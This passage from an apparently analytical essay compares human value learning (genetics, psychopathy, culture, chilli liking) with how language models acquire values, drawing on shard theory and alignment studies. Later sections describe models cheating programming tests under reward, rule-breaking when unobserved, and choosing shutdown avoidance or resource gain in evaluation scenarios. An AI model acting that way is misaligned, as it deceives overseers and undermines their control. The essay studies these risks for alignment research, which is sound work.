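If w is heritable, so is the tendency to adopt the local taboo. But the village, not the genes, determines whether the taboo applies to beef or pork.

Some evidence suggests that genes can influence values through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a score from gene variants that predict neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad. The score also correlated with a pattern across people's values as a whole, as we would expect if a general disposition slightly influenced many values. This is only a correlation and doesn't identify the mechanism.

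Turner and Pope's reply answers the charge that heritability refutes shard theory. But heritability can't do much to support the theory either, because Pope says the theory makes no strong prediction about the level of heritability and rules out only extremes. A theory of inborn values could fit the same numbers. The two theories differ on whether genes affect broad dispositions, as Turner expects, or the particular content of values.

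### Trying lives on for size

Byrnes goes further and argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that reward learning should lead us to expect heritable values. He suggests that reward learning and heritability seem opposed only because people associate reward learning with behaviourism, and imagine parents permanently shaping a child's character by handing out rewards. He thinks this picture is wrong about the role of parents and about how long the effects last.

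Parents control little of a child's reward. Suppose a boy enjoys defiant thoughts for their own sake. He might have 3,000 of them a day, each immediately rewarding. His parents can praise obedience only a few times a day, can't see what he is thinking, and may annoy him when they try. So he learns from them how to get on when they are around.

People also keep learning after they leave home. As they move, change jobs, fall in love and meet people with unfamiliar opinions, they try many ways of thinking and living, at least briefly. They keep the ones that feel right, and these vary because people's inborn drives vary. Byrnes imagines a girl called Alice whose drives would make authoritarian politics appealing, but who never hears a case for it as a child. She can't become an authoritarian until she encounters the idea, which probably happens by adulthood. Heritability therefore rises with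 age, the opposite of what Miller thought a reward theory should predict.

The evidence that political attitudes show this rise is inconsistent. Kandler and colleagues cite earlier research in which genes explained little of the variation in liberalism and conservatism among adolescents but a substantial amount after age 21. They preregistered the prediction that authoritarianism and social dominance would show the same pattern, but the genetic share didn't change significantly across twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. This result doesn't support Byrnes, though the study measured each attitude with only four questions and could have missed a modest increase.

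He also calls it an open question what kind of inborn drive could make authoritarian ideas attractive. Without an answer, his explanation for any particular value is incomplete.

Still, the account sensibly suggests that Alice's culture determines which political ideas she can encounter, and that her drives affect which of them she keeps. How tightly drives limit what culture can teach depends on how often they lead people to reject what they are taught. Heritability can't measure this, because a drive that everyone shares produces no differences between people. We have to look instead at cases where a drive is weak, where many societies arrive at the same rule, and where a culture encourages people to like something that hurts.

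### When a drive is missing: psychopathy

People with psychopathy tend to be callous and manipulative and to feel little guilt, even though they grow up surrounded by norms against hurting others. This suggests that learning a norm is not enough to make someone care about it.

Psychopaths do seem to know the norms. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But they erred by calling everything seriously wrong, perhaps to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that incentive by telling 109 prison inmates that society considers half of the acts on a list wrong even when no rule forbids them, then asking the inmates to identify those acts. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

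Psychopathic offenders differ from other offenders in their response to suffering. In 1997, Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic and 18 other offenders and measured how much they sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. The psychopathic men responded less to pictures of people in distress. They responded normally to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun, so they weren't simply unemotional.

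Extreme callousness appears early and has a large genetic component. In a 2005 study of British 7-year-olds, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 67 per cent of the gap between extremely callous children and the rest, and the shared environment for none of it.

Together these findings are fairly strong evidence that people need some inborn response to others' distress to care normally about harming them, and that instruction alone doesn't replace it. Shard theorists can explain this easily, because a child who isn't bothered by crying gets no punishing signal when she makes someone cry. The findings are harder to explain for those who think that learning a norm is enough to motivate people to follow it.

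But some studies suggest that people with psychopathy also learn poorly from punishment, so a general learning problem might explain part of what looks like a lack of sympathy. The inborn difference also doesn't determine the outcome. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children and their families, and reported in 2016 that severe antisocial behaviour in biological mothers predicted callous behaviour in toddlers who had little or no contact with them. The inherited risk had less effect when adoptive mothers gave a lot of positive reinforcement. This suggests that rewards from other people could partly make up for the inborn difference.

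It is also unclear how many norms depend on this drive. In 2009 Andrea Glenn and colleagues found that adults with higher psychopathy scores cared much less about harm and fairness but no less about respect for authority. That suggests sympathy supports some values and not others, so a callous girl might object to eating beef as much as her sister does. Yet the high scorers were also more willing to break moral standards of every kind for money, so they may have said they respected authority without having internalised the norm.

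### Do all societies share some moral rules?

If inborn drives limit culture, some norms should appear almost everywhere. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven behaviours: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

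Of the 962 judgments Curry and colleagues found, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in the Pacific, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world. Curry and colleagues chose from societies selected to be culturally distinct, so these societies are unlikely to have all borrowed the rules from one another.

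This is good evidence that societies rarely condemn these forms of cooperation as such. It is weaker evidence that every society has all seven rules, because the descriptions of some societies didn't mention one or more of them. Those societies may still have had the missing rules, since an anthropologist may not bother to write down that people approve of helping their children. The researchers also searched for cooperative behaviour, so they would have missed rules unrelated to cooperation, such as a ban on beef, and couldn't discover how much of each society's morality consists of such rules.

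The larger difficulty is explaining why societies agree. Natural selection may have given people drives such as love for their relatives and anger at cheats, and societies may have built their rules on these. But societies also face the same problems, and any group that hunts, farms or fights together does better if its members share the work and return favours. Societies without such rules may have collapsed or copied their neighbours, leaving the same seven rules everywhere even if people's drives played no part. Heyes makes this point about norms in general.

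Research on basic values is similarly ambiguous. Kandler and colleagues describe evidence that people in many countries organise their values in much the same way. For example, those who care most about conformity tend to care less about independence. This shared pattern might reflect how human minds develop, or just that nobody can always obey and also always decide for themselves.

To distinguish drives from shared problems, we need cases where the two would lead to different behavior, and marriage in Taiwan provides one. Some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her with their son so the two could marry. This saved the cost of a wedding and gave the household a daughter-in-law it knew. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that couples who had grown up together had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults, especially if the girl had arrived very young.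 He argued that people develop a sexual aversion to anyone they live with in early childhood.

Adopted girls may have suffered in other ways that harmed their marriages, though this doesn't easily explain why their age on arrival mattered. If Wolf is right, the custom could get people to marry but not reliably to desire each other. That is a clearer sign of an inborn limit than agreement among 60 societies, because here people's feelings went against their culture's norms.

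Even where moral rules are universal, much about how they apply depends on culture. "Help your group" doesn't specify who belongs to the group. The Turkana consider it brave to raid their neighbours' cattle, which the neighbours presumably see as theft. Curry and colleagues' results suggest that moral systems seldom develop in certain directions, but within those limits two societies can still disagree about nearly every particular act.

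### Learning to like pain

Chillies are an example of the opposite case, where an innate drive conflicts with what the culture teaches, and people often learn to like them anyway. Capsaicin hurts everyone at first, so children dislike it without having to learn to.

In 1980 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller described how people in a village in southern Mexico come to like chilli despite its burn. The villagers ate it at almost every meal but kept it out of the youngest children's food. They introduced it in small amounts as the children got older, without forcing them to eat it or particularly rewarding them for it. The children saw their parents and older siblings enjoying it, and by about age 5 to 8 most were choosing it themselves.

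People who liked chilli had come to enjoy the sensation that once put them off, and hadn't just become numb to it. They were only slightly less sensitive to chilli than people who didn't like it, and many preferred a burn just below the level they found unbearable. The village's dogs and pigs ate scraps seasoned with chilli every day, but when the researchers offered them a choice, the animals nearly always took the plain food.

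This is strong evidence that culture can reverse an inborn aversion, and that a reward circuit's first response doesn't determine what someone ends up valuing. How the reversal happens is less clear. The child may be rewarded by the food that comes with the chilli when she is hungry, by her family's pleasure that she eats like a grown-up, or by the excitement of a burn she knows is harmless. She may also be copying what her relatives seem to want, or getting used to something familiar. The animals had the food and the familiarity too, so at least one of the other explanations probably matters.

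Social learning can weaken this aversion even in rats, which have nothing as elaborate as human culture. Rats normally avoid cayenne pepper, but Bennett Galef found in 1989 that they ate more of it after spending time with a rat that had just eaten some.

There are limits to what culture can make people like. The pain of chilli is a false alarm, because capsaicin triggers the sensation of burning without burning the mouth, and even a child can learn this quickly. Coffee, bitter beer and very hot baths set off similar false alarms. Aversions that come from nausea are much harder to overcome. Someone who was sick after eating prawns may be unable to face them for years, even if she knows that a virus was to blame and everyone around her enjoys them. Culture may be much better at overruling inborn signals when experience shows that they are mistaken than when experience keeps confirming them.

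Even a taste that depends on culture can be heritable. Outi Törnwall and colleagues studied young adult twins in Finland, where chilli isn't a traditional food. They estimated in 2012 that genes accounted for 18 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much the twins enjoyed spicy food and its burn. If those twins had grown up in the Mexican village, most would probably have liked chilli by the age of 8.

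## What does each account predict about values learned by gradient descent?

A language model starts training with random parameters, so it has none of the drives that limit what a culture can teach a child. Nothing in it makes chilli painful or smiles pleasant. Its values have to come from the text and rewards its developers choose, or from the way the network learns. If the stages of training are similar enough to the ways people learn, both accounts should make predictions about the values that result.

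### How is training like growing up?

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of human writing. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters so that the token the human writer used becomes a little more probable. Developers usually then train the model in the same way on a smaller set of exemplary answers.

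In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives scores for them. The scores may come from human raters, from another network that predicts how raters would respond, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The first row of this comparison follows Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), which likens a lifetime of learning to a single training run.

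| In people | In a language model |
|---|---|
| The genome, which specifies how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding | The training code, including the reward |
| Predicting what the senses will report | Pretraining |
| Imitating other people and listening to them | Pretraining, then training on exemplary answers |
| Reward strengthening earlier thoughts and actions | Reinforcement learning |
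| Approval from friends and relatives | Scores from raters |

Pretraining appears twice because prediction and imitation are the same thing for a language model. A girl who can predict that her grandmother will say "we don't eat beef" still has to decide what to say herself. A model generates text from its predictions, so training it to predict "we don't eat beef" also makes it more likely to say it.

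The brain may have one learning process that updates beliefs and another that updates desires from reward, as Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If someone tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, your beliefs change but your desires don't. A language model stores beliefs and desires in the same parameters, and pretraining updates them all by the same rule. Imitation should therefore influence a model's behaviour more than a child's.

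### What is the difference between the two updates?

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, π for the probability it gives to an output, and α for the learning rate. The two updates are:

Imitation: θ ← θ + α ∇log π(human token)

Reward: θ ← θ + α R ∇log π(model's own output)

The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of the probability fastest. The formulas differ in whose output they make more likely and in whether they multiply the change by a reward, R. In practice, developers average the change over many examples. They also usually subtract a typical reward from R, so that worse-than-usual answers become less likely.

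This difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose that one particular reply to a dinner invitation, which declines the beef and explains why, has a probability of one in a million. (Six choices in a row with a one-in-ten chance each are enough to make a reply that rare.) We can follow its log odds, z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which start at −13.8. If z is the only thing that training adjusts, each human example of the reply raises it by α(1 − p). With α = 1, the probability grows like this:

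| Human examples | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 15 | 57% |
| 20 | 84% |

Now suppose there are no examples, but the reply earns a reward of 1 and every other reply earns 0. The model has to produce the reply before anything can strengthen it, which takes a million attempts on average. After 10,000 attempts there is still a 99 per cent chance that it has never appeared and that training has changed nothing. The first success raises the probability to 2.7 in a million, so the second takes about another 368,000 attempts. Reaching 84 per cent takes about 1.58 million attempts, instead of 20 examples. (This is the exploration argument in numbers.)

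A smaller learning rate would slow both methods by roughly the same factor. Reward would work much better if near misses earned partial credit, and it already works very well on behaviour that is fairly common. If ten human examples first raise the probability of the reply to 2.1 per cent, reward needs only about 86 attempts to raise it to 84 per cent.

The updates also treat disagreement differently. If 60 per cent of the people in the text refuse beef and 40 per cent eat it, the average push on z from imitation is

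0.6(1 − p) − 0.4p = 0.6 − p

which is zero when p = 0.6. Pretraining therefore reproduces the mixture in the text, without the conformist bias that cultural-evolution theorists attribute to people. If refusing earns R₁ and eating earns R₂, the average push from reward is

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

which doesn't reach zero until one of the two behaviours has disappeared. Even a slight difference in reward can eventually eliminate the minority.

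Developers often prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. If training works perfectly, the result for two competing behaviours is

new odds = old odds × e^((R₁ − R₂)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.2, the odds grow about 148-fold. A behaviour that started at 20 per cent ends at 97 per cent, but one that started at one in a million ends at about one in 6,700.

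### Three sets of predictions

Shard theory predicts that a model's values depend on its history of rewards and the contexts in which it received them. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives the rule of thumb that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. The reward formula also implies that two models with equal scores can end up with different values. Suppose one model earns its reward for arithmetic by calculating, while the other copies from an answer key left in the prompt. Training strengthens calculating in the first and copying in the second, whatever the developers intended.

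The cultural account predicts that values will follow the norms and characters in the training text. If we change the text and keep the rewards, the values should change. Traits should also be learned together, for the same reason that a boy who copies a good hunter learns his rituals as well as how he makes his arrows. If the honest people in the text also tend to be patient, training a model to be honest should make it more patient.

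A combined account predicts that reward will select among dispositions the model learned from text. The same reward should then produce different values in models trained on different text. Reward should also work quickly when it favours a kind of character familiar from that text, and slowly or narrowly when it doesn't.

A thought experiment shows where these predictions diverge. Developers pretrain one model on ordinary writing, including much by and about observant Hindus, and a second on the same writing with that material removed. They then reward both models for declining beef, but only in conversations about restaurants, and test them without further reward.

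| Test | Values follow reward | Values follow text | Reward selects from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering in a restaurant | Both decline beef | Each behaves much as it did before the rewards | Both decline beef, but the first learned faster |
| Planning a school menu | Both avoid beef, but less reliably | Each behaves much as it did before | The first avoids beef much more than the second |
| Deciding what to do about a stray cow | Little change in either | Little change in either | The first becomes more protective, and the second changes little |

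The stray cow is the most informative test, because nobody rewarded either model for anything to do with live animals. But a shard theorist could explain a change afterwards by saying that cows are similar to beef. Shard theory has no general rule for similarity, so its defenders would have to commit to a measure before seeing the results.

Few people hold the first two positions in this pure form. Cultural-evolution theorists developed their account to explain people, and they think approval and punishment help maintain norms. Pope wrote in 2023 that models get their values and goals much more from their training data than from details such as their architecture, and he counts prediction error as a training signal alongside reward. A shard theorist can therefore accept that a language model gets most of its values from text. The predictions in the table test shard theory's distinctive claim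 about reward.

### Does human evolution tell us what to expect?

Some AI researchers think natural selection is a better precedent for AI training than either individual reward learning or culture. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities might at some point generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour did not, which he called the *sharp left turn*. His main analogy was that people use contraception even though natural selection favoured reproduction.

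Pope replies that the human leap in ability had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, he argues, whatever an animal learns dies with it, so only genes can carry information to the next generation. Culture gave people a way round this. Under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he estimates how much difference it made, assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

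2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it keeps about 126,000 updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture would then accumulate information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If culture kept only one part in a million, it would still be about 1,000 times faster. Treating one brain update as equal to one round of selection is the weaker step. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better at accumulating information, but he doesn't measure how much information either process accumulates.

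Pope argues that developers would repeat the human leap only if they ran billions of steps of learning inside each step of an outer process, then deleted everything learned. He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. He also denies that people's indifference to their genes shows what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. A person born today learns afresh from today's rewards, so he considers ancient and modern people two separate training runs. In a footnote, he says that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison than evolution, but that he doesn't find it very informative either.

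Byrnes answered in a comment that the AI industry may have the structure Pope describes. Each company's training run is an inner learner, and the outer process is competition, which leads companies to copy whatever did well. This is a reasonable point about abilities, but it has little bearing on values, because companies also keep their data and methods from one run to the next.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit disputed Pope's historical account instead. Animals have many ways to pass on what they acquire in life, including teaching, imitation and the dams that beavers leave to their young. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which suggests substantial capacity for copying. If that capacity already existed, it is puzzling that our ancestors gained so much from expanding it.

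Kulveit suggests that the decisive change may have been the start of cultural evolution. Once each idea reached more than one new brain on average, ideas could spread, compete and improve across many brains, and outlive all of them. He imagines a world where our ancestors could cast a useful spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. Their brains might have been able to hold the string long before anyone stumbled on it, and progress would have been sudden once someone did. Since we don't know whether culture began in a similar way, he thinks Pope can't rule out a sudden change in AI.

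Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's account of why human progress accelerated, though animal traditions seem to accumulate few improvements. A young beaver that inherits a dam, for example, doesn't obviously inherit a better way to build one. The objection weakens Pope's claim about values less, because each person still acquires values by learning during life, however human culture began, and that learning is what both accounts are meant to explain.

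Byrnes takes a middle position in his January 2025 review of the debate. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but thinks Pope describes only the first of culture's three ingredients: people pass ideas on, select the ones that make sense, and build further ideas on top of them.

In another analogy from Byrnes, a minor goddess called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to have plenty of descendants, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible inborn rewards for things like eating when hungry. She tests the design in Africa, where it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are playing video games indoors, taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them, and worrying about the position of Jupiter.

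Ev stands for the developers, and human learning stands for AI training. Her rewards still work as designed, but people have used their culture to create options she never considered. Byrnes concludes that developers could choose a system's rewards carefully and still be surprised by what it values, especially if it can invent new technology. He acknowledges that Ev was away for 100,000 years and that developers can watch more closely. The story is a better precedent than natural selection because it separates reward from culture, but it doesn't show how large the surprises would be for a model already trained on text about products of human culture such as video games and astrology.

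Language models could also develop something like a culture of their own, since developers train some models on text that earlier models wrote. Pope thinks it is riskier for AI systems to refine their own training data than to improve their own design, because the feedback loop could lead them away from human values.

The mathematics of conformity suggests one way this could happen. Developers often make a model favour more likely outputs when it generates text, and one common setting squares the odds. Suppose 60 per cent of human writers refuse beef, the first model learns from them, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's output. The share of refusals in the generated text then goes from 60 per cent to 69, 84, 96 and 99.8 per cent in four generations, much faster than in the conformist village. If people still write half of each model's training text, they keep supplying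 the minority's values, and the share of refusals in that training text settles at 75 per cent.

### Would an AI care what anyone thought of it?

Everything so far has treated reward as a score for what a model does. Byrnes's approval reward also responds to what a person is thinking. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), he argued that this difference explains much of the disagreement about whether AI will be dangerous. One camp expects powerful AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, while the other points out that neither people nor language models generally behave like that. Byrnes belongs to the first camp, but thinks it needs to explain why people are different.

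His explanation is that approval reward makes certain things feel natural to us that needn't be natural for an AI:

- We expect our values to change as we grow up, and often welcome it. A system that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that until it succeeds.
- We feel that our considered desires come from a different source than our urges, whereas a system without approval reward might have only the urges.
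- We think it normal to be helpful and to accept correction.
- We distrust people who carry out unusual long-term plans that nobody admires. Someone saving for a car, Byrnes thinks, usually feels proud of saving from the first day.
- We rely on norms and institutions to sustain themselves, which works because almost everyone wants to follow and enforce them.
- We find it strange to treat other people as mere tools.

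A developer couldn't easily reproduce this by pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want someone to notice it following them, because the developer can reward only the rule-following they see. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. A system with such a reward can learn that breaking rules is worthwhile so long as nobody catches it.

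People have the same opportunities, so Byrnes has to explain why they don't all learn the same lesson. In his account of compassion, inborn detectors for faces and voices train a part of the brain to recognise other people and what they feel. This part keeps working when nobody is around, but Byrnes suggests that it stops learning. We can add that idea to the learning equation:

V ← V + αm(r − V)

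Here m is 1 when another person is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the same mechanism applies to approval, and the girl has learned to expect disapproval worth −1.5 if she eats beef. She eats five hamburgers alone and no disapproval follows, so r = 0. With α = 0.2, ordinary learning would shrink her expectation to about −0.49, but with m = 0 it stays at −1.5. This would solve the problem of fading, though nobody has shown that the brain learns this way.

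Byrnes says that whether an AI system would have anything like approval reward depends on how developers build it. Language models imitate people who have approval reward, so they show some of the same behaviour. He takes no side on whether this behaviour would last as the models became more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. Systems that learn mainly by reinforcement would lack approval reward unless programmers wrote it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. A system that only maximised a fixed measure of how good the world is would have no place for it.

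Some readers thought Byrnes underestimated what language models already have. One argued that pretraining teaches models to seek approval, along with everything else people do, and that training on raters' scores is almost pure approval reward, which produces flattery when developers overdo it. Byrnes more or less agreed. But by his own distinction, raters' scores are a behaviourist reward, because they depend on what the model writes. Any pride or guilt in a model's behaviour would have to come from the pretraining text, and rewarding other things could erode it.

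The formula for new odds shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that after pretraining a model cheats on a difficult programming task 1 per cent of the time, and that cheating passes the automatic test while honest work fails. With a penalty of β = 0.5, training raises the rate of cheating to about 7 per cent. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the rate rises to 60 per cent. A disposition learned only from text can determine what the model does in a large majority of cases and still be overridden by a modest reward, so the text is a poor substitute for a drive that keeps producing its own reward.

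Another reader suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system would seek approval anyway, because having people on your side is useful in an uncertain world. Byrnes replied that a useful rule isn't the same as a value. He knows why it is usually wise to wear boots in the snow, so he sometimes goes without them. A system that understood why approval is useful could likewise ignore it when it wasn't. This distinction between an instrumental motive and an internalised norm seems right.

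One critic objected to treating ruthlessness as the default, since humans are the only example of general intelligence and most of them care about others. Byrnes answered that about 1 per cent of people are more or less sociopathic, and that ordinary people can understand their enemies' feelings while wanting to hurt them. Research on psychopathy supports his point that social understanding doesn't guarantee concern, because it suggests that people can know a norm and still not care about the harm it forbids. But it doesn't show how often a system would learn the understanding without the concern when it could learn both from the same text.

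Approval reward might also attach to the wrong people. One reader pointed out that we don't care what birds think of our lunch, and an AI system might care as little about our opinions. Another reader said he replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose, and then began to feel proud of selfish acts. Byrnes shares some of these worries and doesn't claim that building approval reward into an AI would make it safe.

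The strongest objection is that the concept of approval is too broad. If approval explains why someone saves for a car, it's hard to think of anything it couldn't explain. We could at least check whether programmers included approval in the reward for a system trained from scratch by reinforcement, but we can't do that for a language model that learned to act as if it wanted approval from text about people who do.

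### Where does the comparison fail?

A language model has no body, so it has nothing like the circuit that sent salt-deprived rats back to the sprayer. It can learn from text that prawns make people sick, but it can't acquire an aversion by getting sick. Children have inborn reactions that make some lessons easier to accept than others, as the couples in Taiwan suggest. Without those reactions, a model should be easier to teach, including by bad teachers, though a network may still learn some patterns more easily than others.

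A language model also has no peers. Its training text describes millions of people being praised and scolded, but nobody praises or scolds the model itself during pretraining. Raters are closer to peers, but they are more like examiners than friends. The model can't look up to some raters and ignore the rest, or leave them for people it likes better. Byrnes himself lists growing up "with a human body at human speed in a human society" among the things AI systems don't do.

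A child also chooses whom to imitate, by skill, prestige and similarity. The imitation formula weights every token equally, whoever wrote it, unless developers remove some sources or repeat others. The model therefore learns to continue the writing of many kinds of people, and has to infer from the context which kind of person is writing. It is more like an actor who can play anyone in a village than a child who has absorbed the village's norms. Further training can make one role much more common, but it doesn't necessarily remove the others.

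Developers control a model's rewards far more than parents control a child's. A developer can score every answer a model gives in training, so the old behaviourist picture of upbringing may fit models better than it fitted children. The danger is that a model learns to do whatever scores well, even when it isn't what the developers wanted. Byrnes gives the extreme example of a system that earns good ratings by kidnapping the raters' families.

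Many developers also stop updating a model's parameters before they release it, so α is 0 from then on and the model's dispositions can't fade from lack of reward, as the girl's might. They also can't change in response to users, except within a single conversation or through notes that the system keeps.

Finally, children and language models learn from reward and culture in different orders. A child gets rewards from birth, years before she understands a norm, and on Pope and Turner's account those early rewards affect which situations she later seeks out and learns from. A language model usually gets its first reward after it has been trained on more text than any person could read. By then it can already produce many different characters, and reward can strengthen some of them over others, so this order favours the combined account. A fairer test of shard theory would mix reward into pretraining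 from the start and compare the result with a model given the same text and rewards in the usual order.

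## What have experiments on trained models found?

The test with the two models and the stray cow is still a thought experiment, but researchers have changed models' training text or rewards and measured the results. Some measured what the model said it valued and others measured what it chose. A model's stated values and its choices can differ a great deal.

### A network that learned from reward alone

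An early test of shard theory used a small network that had never seen any text. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, then put the cheese elsewhere and recorded where the network went (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

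In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted its choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach the cheese, the network was more likely to go for it when it was close in a straight line, much as the baby reaches for a pouch in front of her.

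Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that, at one stage of its processing, 11 of 128 grids of activity tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the network to a place they had picked by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, with no further training. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking circuits that they hadn't found.

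This fits shard theory well, because the network had two goals that depended on context, and neither was reward itself. But pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner had earned the same reward in training, so most theories of reward learning would allow for a mixture of the two. We also can't learn anything about culture from a network that wasn't trained on text.

### What happens when the text changes?

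Turner later warned that if most writing about AI describes machines that deceive people and seize power, a model trained on it might learn to behave that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) credit his writing as an influence and test the idea directly.

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most documents about AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted,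 but offered the AI a benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

The synthetic documents covered only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
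| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios that no document had covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Because there were two options, a model answering at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 could mean that the model had become less decided rather than more malicious. The fall from 45 to 31 when the researchers removed text about AI is better evidence that ordinary writing on the subject has a bad influence.

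None of these models had received any reward, so the differences came from text alone. The results also resemble the human tendency to learn from people like oneself. The models were trained on text about a great many humans, but when they were told that they were AI assistants, their answers depended on the text about AI in their training data.

All four models then had the same post-training, which consisted of example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model given good examples earlier did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily remove bad behaviour that a model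 has already learned to represent.

Adding the good examples only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Models given them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 per cent for models given them only at the end. Developers can therefore change a model's values without restarting pretraining.

The study has important limits. Picking an option in a quiz is closer to stating a value than to acting on one, and the models were too small for realistic tasks. Pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run. Most importantly for the comparison with shard theory, the post-training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning that now plays a large part in training the best models.

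A model can learn a rule from description alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. We would hope that a child who hears that her family doesn't eat beef would follow that rule in the same way, but answering in German doesn't require giving anything up.

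### How much does later training change what a model says?

Post-training has at least two parts, and they affect a model's stated values differently. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, covering 11 topics. They had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

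Training on example answers changed the models quickly. One model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration, and reached roughly that level in the first 9 per cent of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, became 15 points more likely to answer supportively and hardly more likely to answer neutrally. These shifts match the datasets, as about 72 per cent of the relevant material in WildChat was neutral, while 67 per cent of it in Alpaca was supportive. Both datasets exist to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was unintended, much as people who copy a good hunter's methods may also pick up his rituals.

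The models then trained on pairs of answers, one of which raters had preferred. Bhatia and colleagues report that this changed the models' stances very little. That seems slightly too strong, since two of their three methods made answers on climate change 20 and 27 points more supportive. But the changes were usually smaller, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in length, tone and style, not in their position on the topic, so training hardly favoured one position over another.

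To check this, the researchers wrote pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. The results depended on the method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate model to score answers, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposed answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because few of the model's answers had opposed immigration to begin with. Proximal policy optimisation, which learns from a reward score and penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, changed almost nothing in either direction until the researchers weakened the penalty.

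Reward changed models' stated values when it favored some over others and the penalty allowed the change, so these findings don't show that reward is weak. The experiments began after pretraining, so they don't measure how much of a model's outlook was already in place.

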